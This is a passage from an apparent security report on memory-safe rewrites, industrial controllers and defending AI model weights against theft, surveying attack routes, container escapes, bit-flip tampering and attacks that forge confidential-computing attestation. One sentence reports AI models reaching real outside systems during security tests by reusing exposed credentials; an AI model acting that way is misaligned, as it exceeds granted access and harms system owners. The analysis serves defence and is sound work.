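Alexopoulos and colleagues doubted that old code only looks safe because nobody searches it, since they did not think people searched old code very differently from even older code. But their fuzzing results suggest that a flaw can survive for years even in code that people have searched. They had expected fuzzers to uncover a batch of very old flaws in Linux around 2016 and then to catch new ones sooner, which would shorten lifetimes, but they saw neither effect. In the kernel's USB drivers, one researcher reported a batch of flaws in 2017 and another batch in 2019, and some of the flaws that fuzzing found there were more than 13 years old.

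Studies covering longer periods are somewhat more encouraging. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. Their data end in 2020, before language models could search either codebase for vulnerabilities.

The 27-year-old flaw that AI found in OpenBSD doesn't refute the model by itself. With a half-life of 1,041 days, about one flaw in 700 would survive 27 years, so a search that turns up thousands of flaws should find a few very old ones. A better test would compare the ages of all the flaws AI finds in a project with the ages of the flaws people had already found there. If the AI's finds were much older on average, that would mean old code contains many flaws that people had been unable to find.

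With such a hidden stock, the model's estimate of the remaining flaws would be far too low. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that people can find and another 1,000 that they can't. After ten years, 88 of the first group and all of the second remain. The model's estimate would be that 9% of the flaws are left, but the true share would be 54%. An attacker with a good enough AI system could find the remaining flaws.

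Writing new code in safe languages makes sense either way, but whether to rewrite old code as well is disputed. In the blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Google says that the returns on rewriting diminish as code ages. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who now runs a company that secures AI-written code, takes a different view of critical libraries in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (2026). He compares spending millions on repeated searches and patches with rewriting a library once in Rust. Better attacking models would not weaken Rust's protection.

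Google's argument is stronger for a large codebase that a paid team constantly searches and changes, while Cable's is stronger for a small, widely shared library that processes data from untrusted sources, especially if its flaws survive as long as OpenSSL's. AI could also make rewriting less urgent. If defenders used it to cut the half-life of flaws to one year, about 3% of the original flaws would remain after five years. But maintainers would have to write the patches, and many already can't keep up.

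### Translating C into Rust

Automated tools could do much of the rewriting. DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme began work in June 2025 with six teams, whose methods range from machine learning to formal analysis of programming languages.

A tool called c2rust translates C into Rust mechanically, but the result gains little safety because it still handles raw memory addresses throughout. Wallach demonstrates this with a C program of a few lines that prints a greeting with the user's name. The translation is more than 30 lines long, the function that prints the greeting is marked unsafe, and the program crashes just as the original does if the user gives no name. Android's Rust, by contrast, is almost all safe code.

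TRACTOR aims for code that a skilled Rust programmer might have written. Wallach reports that DARPA has tested the teams on small, purpose-written C programs, some with deliberately awkward features. DARPA scored the teams on how often their translations failed and how natural the resulting Rust was. Wallach considered it too early to say which team was ahead. Translating these programs is far easier than translating a real operating system.

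Language models can also convert code. When Wallach asked Google's Gemini to translate a small C login program into safe, simple Rust, Gemini removed the overflow and gave the password variable a better name. Larger projects were harder for the models of 2025. On CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects with tests, the best model in the original study completed only 15 in a single attempt. That result is too old to be a good guide to the models of late 2026.

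Some people have set far more ambitious goals. The Great Refactor, a proposal that the Washington think tank Institute for Progress published in 2025, would spend $100 million to convert 100 million lines of open-source code by 2030. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, set a target of a million lines per engineer per month. He later said that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows this way. In August 2026 David Weston, also of Microsoft, told SiliconANGLE that companies should use the productivity they gain from AI to build software in memory-safe languages or convert existing code to them.

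The Great Refactor's budget comes to $1 a line, a thousandth of the industry estimate that Wallach cites. Generating the code may cost even less. In early 2026 Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in Rust for roughly $20,000, or 20 cents a line. Wallach links to this project on a slide about whether TRACTOR is still needed. He answers that translating code is hard, but showing that the new program does the same thing as the old one is harder.

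### Showing that the new program is equivalent

Gemini's translation did not behave exactly like the original. If the user gives no password, the C program crashes, while the Rust version exits quietly. The C program also sets aside only eight bytes for an eight-letter password, with no room for the byte that marks the end of the text, so even the correct password overflows the buffer. Nobody would want a translation to preserve that mistake, but in a million-line program, a strange behaviour may be either an error or something another system relies on, and often no one is left who knows which.

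The usual way to check a conversion is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Anthropic's agents could check their compiler against extensive existing tests and an established compiler, but Wallach notes that old codebases often lack good tests. Random inputs can miss rare differences. If the new version behaves differently on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the difference.

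Formal verification could catch what tests miss, because a proof of equivalence would cover every input. Weston says agents using formal verification at Microsoft found a flaw that would have been "pretty catastrophic", in code that had passed all its tests and been analysed by human experts. But someone must still specify what counts as equivalent, including which of the old program's mistakes the new one may correct.

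People also have to be willing to switch to the translated code. At 200 lines an hour, one careful reading of a translated Linux would take 200,000 hours, or more than 100 person-years. That much work may be acceptable for such an important program, but the people best qualified to do it are the maintainers, who are already overwhelmed by reports of flaws. Wallach expects them to demand strong evidence before they abandon their old code. They would be right to, because a translation that introduces an unnoticed logic error into a login check could do more harm than the memory errors it removes.

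As code becomes easier to translate, the bottleneck moves from writing the new version to checking and approving it. Small parsers with many sample files to test against will probably be easy to replace soon. Kernels and hypervisors will take longer, because their behaviour depends on timing and on particular hardware.

### Pumps, switches and old controllers

Translated software still has to be installed, which is hardest in operational technology. Plants often keep a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as pumps and valves, for decades. If owners replaced each controller after 20 years, at a steady pace, they would replace 5% a year. Even if every new controller from 2027 on were memory-safe, half of those in use in 2037 would date from before the change.

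Installing new software on the old controllers would be quicker, but it may require stopping the process they control. If a plant shuts down for maintenance every two years, a patch waits an average of one year. An attacker who gained two exploits a month against that plant would hold an average of 24 usable ones. The half-lives measured in source code don't apply here, because a flaw that developers fixed years ago remains in a controller that nobody has updated.

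Safety rules cause further delay. A certificate for a safety system usually covers a particular version of its software, so a new version needs new evidence. Wallach reports that several vendors sell Rust compilers qualified for use in cars under ISO 26262, and that others are planned for aircraft, railways and spacecraft. These compilers remove one obstacle, but the manufacturer still has to certify the finished product. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, there may be no source code to translate and nobody entitled to approve a change.

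Attackers are already targeting these machines. EPA's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) warned in April that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting internet-connected controllers, including ones made by Rockwell Automation. The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* describes intrusions at dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states during the summer, allegedly also by Iranian hackers.

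In August, US agencies described a separate campaign against Siemens S7 controllers. According to NSA (2026), the attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools to study the controllers and develop ways to attack them. The advisory covers every generation of the series, from the old S7-200 to the safety versions of the current S7-1500 (Paganini, 2026).

Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial systems, told The Record that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He added that most owners of exposed controllers don't know about the exposure because an outside supplier made the connection. Owners can't protect a connection they don't know about, whatever language the controller's software is written in.

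### What CISA's red teams used

In August 2026 CISA published the results of simultaneous exercises in which its red teams attacked two critical infrastructure organisations, one in the government services sector and one that runs water or wastewater systems. The red teams gained full control of the Windows domain at both and got into their cloud systems.

*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the red team exploited a web application at Organisation A that still had its default passwords. The team used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address and took over four workstations. It also read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed, and nobody had. The staff did receive one real alert, but they couldn't work out who owned the affected system and dismissed it as a false alarm.

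Organisation B responded much better. Its staff isolated each infected workstation within 2 to 20 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). To continue the exercise, CISA had insiders at the organisation run the red team's program on an ordinary machine. From there, the team found a password in a configuration file and used it to take over the domain.

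These were the main weaknesses the teams used, with a remedy for each:

| Weakness | Organisation | What would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Default passwords in a web application | A | Unique passwords set at installation |
| Certificate settings that let an ordinary user obtain an administrator's certificate | A | Corrected settings |
| Passwords stored as plain text | A and B | Encrypted storage |
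| Cloud keys that never expired | A | Short-lived keys |
| Applications with access to all employees' email | A and B | Narrower permissions |

All of them are configuration errors, so a change of programming language would have removed none of them. Better product design could have prevented some. For example, if a product won't start until the owner chooses a password, no customer can leave the default in place.

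The red team at Organisation B also reached a computer that was meant to control access to the pumps and other equipment on the operational network. The computer couldn't connect to the internet, so the team couldn't control it remotely, and the staff quarantined it. The team never entered the operational systems. In this one case, a simple restriction on outgoing connections still worked after the red team had taken over the domain.

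Two organisations are a small sample, and red teams usually take the easiest route. If both organisations fixed their passwords and permissions, the next red team would have more reason to look for software flaws, and memory safety would begin to matter. For organisations with weak passwords and permissions, rewriting software for memory safety should not be the first priority.

### Roadmaps without a scorecard

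Governments have mostly tried to persuade software makers to adopt memory-safe languages. In December 2023, CISA and other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom urged them to publish memory-safety roadmaps (CISA, 2023). Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities* lists what a roadmap should include, such as dated phases, a date for starting to use memory-safe languages in new systems, developer training and a plan for handling external code.

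CISA and the FBI later set a deadline of 1 January 2026, but Crouse (2024), in *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, points out that these were non-binding recommendations. In June 2025, CISA and the NSA published guidance for organisations that want to adopt memory-safe languages, covering the main obstacles and practical ways around them (CISA, 2025).

It isn't clear how many vendors complied, as CISA had published no overall count by May 2026. About 300 companies had signed its broader Secure by Design pledge, and several, including Cloudflare and Fortinet, had published progress reports that mentioned memory-safety roadmaps. The deadline required only a plan, so a vendor could meet it without converting any code.

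Buyers and courts could apply more pressure. US government purchasing guidance increasingly refers to Secure by Design, and Today's General Counsel's *New US Software Security Standards Target Critical Infrastructure Protection* warns that vendors who ignore CISA's advice face a growing risk of negligence claims. Purchasing rules probably have more effect on new products, since a large buyer can refuse to buy unsafe ones, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after the damage and requires the customer to prove that the vendor's choice of programming language was negligent. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, but it does not require memory-safe languages. None of these measures would do much to secure controllers whose manufacturers have gone out of business.

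Government support for infrastructure owners is shrinking in the United States. Alger (2026) reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that CISA will roll back services for critical infrastructure. Small utilities may be affected most, because they are the least likely to employ their own security specialists.

In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure were likely within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. NCSC's head, Richard Horne, gave examples such as electricity switching, sluice gates and refrigeration. Attackers had recently disrupted refrigeration in French supermarkets, and according to the UK and EU governments, Russia's security service had attacked Poland's power grid in December 2025. That attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people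 had it succeeded.

If owners replace 5% of controllers a year, they will have replaced only about a tenth of them by the end of 2028. But ABC News reports that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI more to expand existing tactics than to discover new vulnerabilities. In June, Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported Horne's similar forecast that hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. Owners can often block such attacks without waiting for new equipment.

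### Protection without a rewrite

The most urgent step is to disconnect old controllers from the public internet, as the NSA advises. The agency also recommends strong access controls, patches and monitoring. A controller that doesn't accept connections from the internet may still have all its flaws, but an attacker must first take over another machine that can reach it. Owners also have to check what their suppliers have connected.

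If people outside the plant only need to see readings, the owner can install a one-way link, often called a data diode. In one common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the plant's end and only a light sensor at the other. Temperatures and pressures can leave the plant, but the link has no hardware to carry a command back, so even an attacker who finds a flaw in the receiving computer can't send anything through it. But engineers can't use the link for remote maintenance either, and they may be tempted to add an ordinary connection that defeats its purpose.

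Where commands must reach an old controller, the owner can put a small gateway in front of it. The gateway reads each message, checks that it is well formed and permitted, and creates a clean copy for the controller. It might allow an operator to change a pump's speed within a safe range but never to replace the controller's program. The same approach protected the unverified flight computer in DARPA's helicopter. A gateway needs relatively little code, so it is practical to write it in Rust and perhaps verify the most important rules. The new CHERI microcontrollers may also suit this job.

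Replacing an exposed parser does the same for a larger program, as with Chromium's new Rust parsers. Wallach warns that a buggy parser in a safe language can still cause harm, because programs make security decisions based on its output. But bugs in such a parser are much less likely to give an attacker control of the whole process.

None of these devices can distinguish a real engineer from an attacker with the engineer's stolen password, and a USB stick carried into the plant bypasses the gateway. Proctor therefore advises owners to plan for losing control of a PLC. They need a way to check what the equipment is doing when the screens may be wrong, and staff who know how to run it safely by hand.

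## Which routes to model weights hardening would close

Plant staff can often keep a pump running by hand while they remove an attacker from its controller. An AI developer has no such fallback once someone has copied a model's weights, so its defences have to prevent the copying. In a training cluster, however, a great deal of software can read the weights.

### Where the weights go

The cluster does its arithmetic on accelerators, mostly NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). One B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The two terabytes of a trillion-weight model would fill 11 of them. A server commonly holds eight, so the owner has to spread the model over at least two servers and send data between them.

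The training program periodically saves a checkpoint so it can resume after a crash. If it keeps the last 50, storage holds 50 copies of the weights, and the later ones are nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Researchers load more copies to test or retrain the model, and inference servers, which may be in other buildings, load copies to answer users' requests. A copy usually passes through the ordinary memory of the server (the host) on its way from storage to an accelerator.

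Several layers of software handle these copies. A scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes assigns jobs to machines, so whoever controls it can run programs on all of them. On each machine, a container runtime starts the job, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects the container to the GPUs. Inside the container, a machine-learning library such as PyTorch or an inference program such as vLLM reads the weights. The GPU driver, which runs partly in the operating-system kernel, passes them to the GPU, which has its own firmware. A hypervisor separates teams or customers who share the machine, and the management controller runs beneath all of these layers. The Linux kernel, the driver and the fast parts of PyTorch are mostly written in C or C++.

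The library, the driver and the GPU's firmware have to handle the weights. The hypervisor, the host's kernel and the management controller don't have to, but their privileges usually let them reach the weights anyway. Hardening can make the first group safer, and it could in principle block the second group's access entirely.

### Thirty-eight methods and five levels

RAND (2024) asked more than 30 experts how someone might steal the weights of a leading model, and sorted 38 methods into nine categories. Four cover ordinary digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, obtaining credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a less secure copy. A fifth covers AI-specific methods, such as exploiting machine-learning software or training an imitation on the model's answers. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps and emissions),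 physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

By a rough count, eight of the 38 routes rely mainly on coding mistakes that a memory-safe language or a proof could remove. They are the four ways of running unauthorised code, two ways of breaking access control and two of the AI-specific methods. Unusual access, physical access and human intelligence account for 15. The count doesn't measure risk, since attackers might use one of the eight every time, but it gives an idea of how many routes better code would leave open.

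RAND also defined five security levels, each by the attacker it should stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---:|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
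| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but much less about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Each security level is defined by the attackers it should stop, so AI changes what an owner must do to reach it. RAND rated the feasibility of each attack method in 2024, when finding a zero-day took scarce experts. A criminal syndicate with a strong enough model can now find flaws that used to require a much more capable group, though the model is much less help in planting a spy or entering a guarded building. An owner who wants SL3 today probably needs some of the software defences that RAND reserved for SL4.

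### Flaws in the cluster's software

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit has had three serious flaws in recent years. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) rates the flaw described earlier, which let a container image take over its host, at 9.0 out of 10 for severity. It classes the cause as an untrusted search path, a logic error in which a program looks for code in a place an attacker can influence. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes the second flaw, a race condition that lets an attacker change something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates it 8.5. The third flaw, from 2024, was of the same kind and also let attackers escape the container, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover*.

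Rust wouldn't reliably have prevented any of the three. Its rules stop two threads from changing the program's own memory at once without coordination, but they don't cover files that another program can change. Capabilities help more with this kind of race. If a program opens a file once and keeps the handle, it checks and uses the same file, even if somebody has since given that file's name to a different file.

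Wiz, a security firm that investigated these flaws, calls container escapes a systemic risk across AI clouds. It had used similar escapes to reach sensitive customer data at two hosting services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz sells protection against such problems, but the toolkit's record supports its view. Relying on containers alone to separate an untrusted job from valuable weights is a considerable risk.

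Inference servers have more conventional flaws. In November 2026, VulnCheck disclosed an out-of-bounds write in llama.cpp, a C and C++ program that many people use to run models on their own computers. The flaw is in an optional component that spreads a model's work over several machines. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports a severity of 9.8, because anyone who can connect to that component could run code without logging in. A memory-safe language would have prevented this error. Large developers mostly use other inference software, so the flaw is only indirect evidence about theirs.

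Attackers often don't need a flaw in the code. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, of which only 2% required HTTP authentication. Many probably run free models with no secrets in their weights. But one forgotten test server without authentication could expose a valuable model, whatever programming language its developers used.

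Model files can also carry malicious code. Pickle, Python's traditional format for saving objects, lets a file include instructions that run when a program loads it, so anyone who loads a downloaded model in this format may be running a stranger's code. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and a description of their layout, which removes this class of flaw without a change of programming language or a formal proof. But the problem persists. In June 2026, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw through which a malicious model could run code on the machine of anyone who loaded it. Hugging Face runs the most popular site for sharing models. A flaw like this is best classed as a logic error, because the software executes something it should treat as data.

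### Beneath the operating system

Because management controllers work independently of the main operating system, an attacker who takes one over may keep access after the owner reinstalls everything else (InfoQ, 2026). NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits.

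Patches for these controllers don't always work. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes two flaws that the security firm Binarly found after Supermicro, a large server maker, had patched an earlier one. Both are logic errors in how the controller decides whether new firmware is genuine. In August 2026, the researcher hdm (2026) presented further findings about management controllers and released a tool that helps owners look for them on their networks. Cutting the controllers off from ordinary networks is much quicker than rewriting their firmware, and it helps against both memory errors and logic errors.

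Accelerators add flaws in the hardware itself. Repeatedly accessing one part of a memory chip can flip bits in a neighbouring part, an effect called Rowhammer. In April 2026, researchers disclosed the GPUBreach attack, which uses such flips to read and write anywhere in a GPU's memory. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, the attack then uses newly discovered memory errors in NVIDIA's drivers to take full control of the host. A memory-safe driver would have blocked this second step but not the first, which may be enough to read another user's weights on a shared GPU.

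Two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reached the host. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes an account of GeForge being demonstrated on an RTX 3060, a gaming card. GPUBreach targets GDDR6 memory (ThaiCERT, *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise*, 2026). Accelerators for training large models use high-bandwidth memory instead, so these results are more a warning about drivers than evidence that the same attack works in a training cluster.

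Attackers can also flip bits in a model's weights to ruin it without stealing it. In one common 16-bit number format, changing a single bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which overwhelms the other values in any calculation that uses it. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% with one flip. More careful changes can be harder to notice. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the security firm Eclypsium remotely altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA platform in under a minute, and the model then advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. NVIDIA replied that strong memory-access protections block this type of attack.

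These are the main cases by type:

| Component | Year | Type of flaw | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 2025 | Logic error | Container takes over the host |
| Supermicro management controllers | 2025 | Logic error | Malicious firmware that survives a reinstallation |
| NVIDIA GPU memory and drivers (GPUBreach) | 2026 | Hardware fault and memory errors | Full control of the host |
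| Hugging Face software | 2026 | Logic error | Malicious model runs code |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 2026 | Logic error | Attacker runs code and gains privileges |
| Exposed AI endpoints | 2026 | Configuration fault | Strangers can reach the server |
| llama.cpp inference server | 2026 | Memory error | Attacker runs code without logging in |

The seven cases suggest that rewriting the cluster's software in Rust would still leave attackers serious ways in, particularly through the tools that set up containers and check firmware. With only seven cases, chosen because they became public, we can't give a reliable proportion.

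### Confidential computing on accelerators

Confidential computing is meant to keep model weights hidden from software that doesn't need to see them. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or on the network, but a program has to decrypt the file to use it, and the host's kernel and hypervisor can then read the decrypted data. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have.

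A GPU has to become part of this protected area. Much of NVIDIA's design for doing this on its H100 is secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how it operates by intercepting messages between the software and the chip. When the system starts, the driver inside the confidential virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU agree on a secret, from which they derive encryption keys. The driver encrypts the weights and places them in ordinary memory, where the host can see only encrypted data. The GPU fetches the weights, decrypts them and keeps them in its own memory, which a firewall protects from outside access.

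The GPU can't calculate with encrypted weights, so they have to be unencrypted somewhere inside it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links. *Confidential LLM Inference* also describes memory encryption on Blackwell, as do Asad and Grunseid, but neither source tested it.

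Before sending any weights, the owner needs to know that the machine at the other end really has these protections. This is the purpose of attestation:

1. The hardware computes fingerprints of the software that started in the virtual machine and on the GPU.
2. It signs them with keys that depend on secrets built into the chips.
3. The owner's key service checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the fingerprints are on an approved list.
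4. If both checks succeed, the service releases the key that decrypts the weights.

A valid attestation report proves that a genuine chip started approved software in its protected mode, provided that the signing keys are still secret. It doesn't prove that the software is free of flaws. If the inference program inside the virtual machine has a memory error, an attacker who exploits it is inside the protected area. The report also doesn't prove where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

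NVIDIA's protection also depends on the main processor. Gu and colleagues explain that it works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and that anyone who takes over that virtual machine also controls the GPU. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues find that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification still rely on the processor, and they want future accelerators to enforce both without it. The owner must also trust the manufacturers, which according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) means trusting Intel's hardware supply chain and firmware, or AMD's security processor and key distribution.

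Reduced speed is no longer a strong objection to using this protection for inference. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared the same server of eight B200 GPUs with the protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost 1–3% of its speed, though standard settings could slow it by 30–40%. Training lost 10–13%, because the GPUs exchange much more data and have to encrypt all of it. At 10%, a 90-day training run would take 100 days. The benchmark covered only one server, so the slowdown for a cluster of thousands remains uncertain.

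### Broken attestation

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing that uses a small device placed between a memory module and the motherboard. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). According to The Hacker News (2025), two attacks published shortly before it, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on the DDR5 memory in current servers.

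In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, where earlier work had suggested about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them forge its attestation reports, and they presented another computer's NVIDIA report as their own. Their machine passed both checks while running its GPU work with no protection. A key service that trusted the machine would have given it the key to the weights. Intel says it can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update, and both Intel and AMD regard physical attacks of this kind as out of scope.

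*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), published in May, uses software alone, without physical access, to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their signing keys. An attacker who already controls the host can then forge a report for any firmware version, so a key service gains nothing by requiring the newest one. Milan was AMD's first generation with this form of protection, and the attack may not work on later ones. A new cluster can exclude Milan, but the attack is still troubling because confidential computing is mainly supposed to protect against a malicious host.

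These attacks matter more when the developer runs its model in someone else's data centre. It can't watch the machines there, so it relies on attestation, which TEE.fail weakens. In the developer's own cluster, an attacker first has to get past the guards. The developer can also list the individual processors it owns and have the key service reject all others, which is one of the remedies Chuang and colleagues describe.

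The risk grows with the number of servers, though. If a cluster has 10,000 servers and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having been tampered with, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. One may be enough to expose the weights if the key service gives every server access to all of them.

Confidential computing is still worth having. RAND made it part of SL4, and the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw it as the next strategic step. An attacker who takes over the hypervisor could probably steal the weights without it, but must still defeat its protections when it is in place. However, the code and hardware behind those protections are largely secret, so outsiders can't check them as they can check seL4's proofs.

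### Routes and defences

The table below rates each method assuming that it covers all the relevant code and that its trusted computing base works correctly. "Closed" means the method would remove the route. "Narrowed" means the attacker would need something more to use the route, or would get less from it.

| Route to the weights | Memory-safe code | Formal verification | Capabilities and sandboxes | Confidential computing |
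|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error in an inference server | Closed | Closed | Narrowed | Untouched |
| Memory error in a hypervisor or host kernel | Closed | Closed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Logic error in container tools | Untouched | Closed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Model file that runs code | Untouched | Closed | Narrowed | Untouched |
| Flaw in a management controller | Narrowed | Closed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
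| Exposed server or forgotten copy | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Stolen credentials | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Insider with authorised access | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Tampered software library | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Tampered chip | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Physical access to a server | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed |
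| Emissions from the hardware | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Imitation trained on the model's answers | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

Formal verification has the most "closed" entries, but they are also the most hypothetical, because nobody has verified a complete inference server or the firmware of an ordinary management controller. Capabilities and sandboxes close no routes by themselves, but they help with more routes than memory safety does because they limit what intruders can do, however they got in.

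Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Proving the login code correct doesn't stop an intruder who has a genuine password, but giving the account little authority limits what the intruder can do. RAND recommends that people work with weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. A researcher could hold a capability to run an experiment on the model and receive the results, without the right to read the weights file. A thief with that researcher's password would have the same limits.

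Such an interface also restricts insiders, though the people who maintain it can misuse their position. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface makes this disagreement less important because it lets many people use the model while few can copy it.

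Tampering, physical access and emissions need other defences: trusted suppliers, inspections, guards and shielding. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that attackers could plant backdoors in cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. It also says today's AI hardware is poorly defended against attackers who measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Independent researchers find it hard to check these defences because manufacturers keep the designs private.

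RAND concludes that extra investment in one category "does not compensate for gaps in securing against another". Suppose that in a given year there is a 6% chance of theft through software flaws, 4% through stolen credentials, 2% through insiders and 1% through tampering or physical access. If these are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 12%. Removing every software flaw would lower it only to about 7%, because the other routes would remain open.

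That calculation slightly understates the benefit of hardening, because attackers combine routes. Someone with a stolen password may still need a kernel flaw to get from that account to the weights. If half of the credential thefts depend on such a flaw, removing the flaws lowers the total to about 5%. The percentages are invented, but the pattern should hold for any cluster whose owner has neglected to secure the other routes.

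### Clusters compared with a power grid

A training cluster is easier to harden than a power grid in several ways. A grid's equipment is spread over thousands of substations under many owners, and some of it is decades old. A leading developer could confine its most valuable weights to a few sites, where one company decides what to buy and what may run. IAPS notes that operators in the United States plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, and that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later.

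New construction also quickly reduces the share of old equipment. If a developer doubles its computing capacity in a year, at least half of that capacity is new by the end of the year, even if it retires no old machines. A requirement added to its purchase orders now could apply to most of its capacity within two years.

Shutdowns also do less harm in a training cluster than in a power grid. When a memory-safe program halts because of an error, a training run loses the work since its last checkpoint, but if the program helps run a grid, a hospital may lose power. A developer can therefore choose defences that shut a machine down whenever something looks wrong, although this is less true of inference servers with paying customers.

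Developers change AI software all the time, while a relay in a substation may run the same program for 15 years. Asad and Grunseid's measurements took several weeks and covered two releases of vLLM. A proof about such a program could be out of date before anyone finished it, unless AI agents can repair proofs as quickly as programmers break them. Researchers also need to run new code of their own, often with direct access to the model, while a grid operator can forbid unfamiliar programs altogether.

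The attackers may also be more determined. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Power grids face state attackers too, but stolen weights are immediately useful to a spy, while sabotaging a grid in peacetime mainly risks retaliation. Attackers with less money can also get in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude.

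A company with a large budget won't necessarily spend it on security. IAPS argues that developers are likely to underinvest because much of the harm from a theft would fall on national security and on other companies. Developers that accept slower training and restricted access for security also fall behind competitors that don't.

On balance, a cluster looks easier to harden than a grid, provided its owner doesn't try to harden all of it. Researchers can keep changing their code if it runs in a sandbox without permission to copy the weights. The parts that most need to be memory-safe or verified are the service that releases keys, the interface to the weights and the layer that isolates virtual machines. These can be fairly small, and their rules don't have to change with every new idea about training.

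## Whether secure AI clusters can be built in time

The key service, the interface to the weights and the isolation layer are small pieces of software. Protecting a model also requires a suitable building, chips with the right security features and staff the owner can trust. Some of these requirements take years to meet. Two designs from 2026 describe such a site.

### The SL5 Standard

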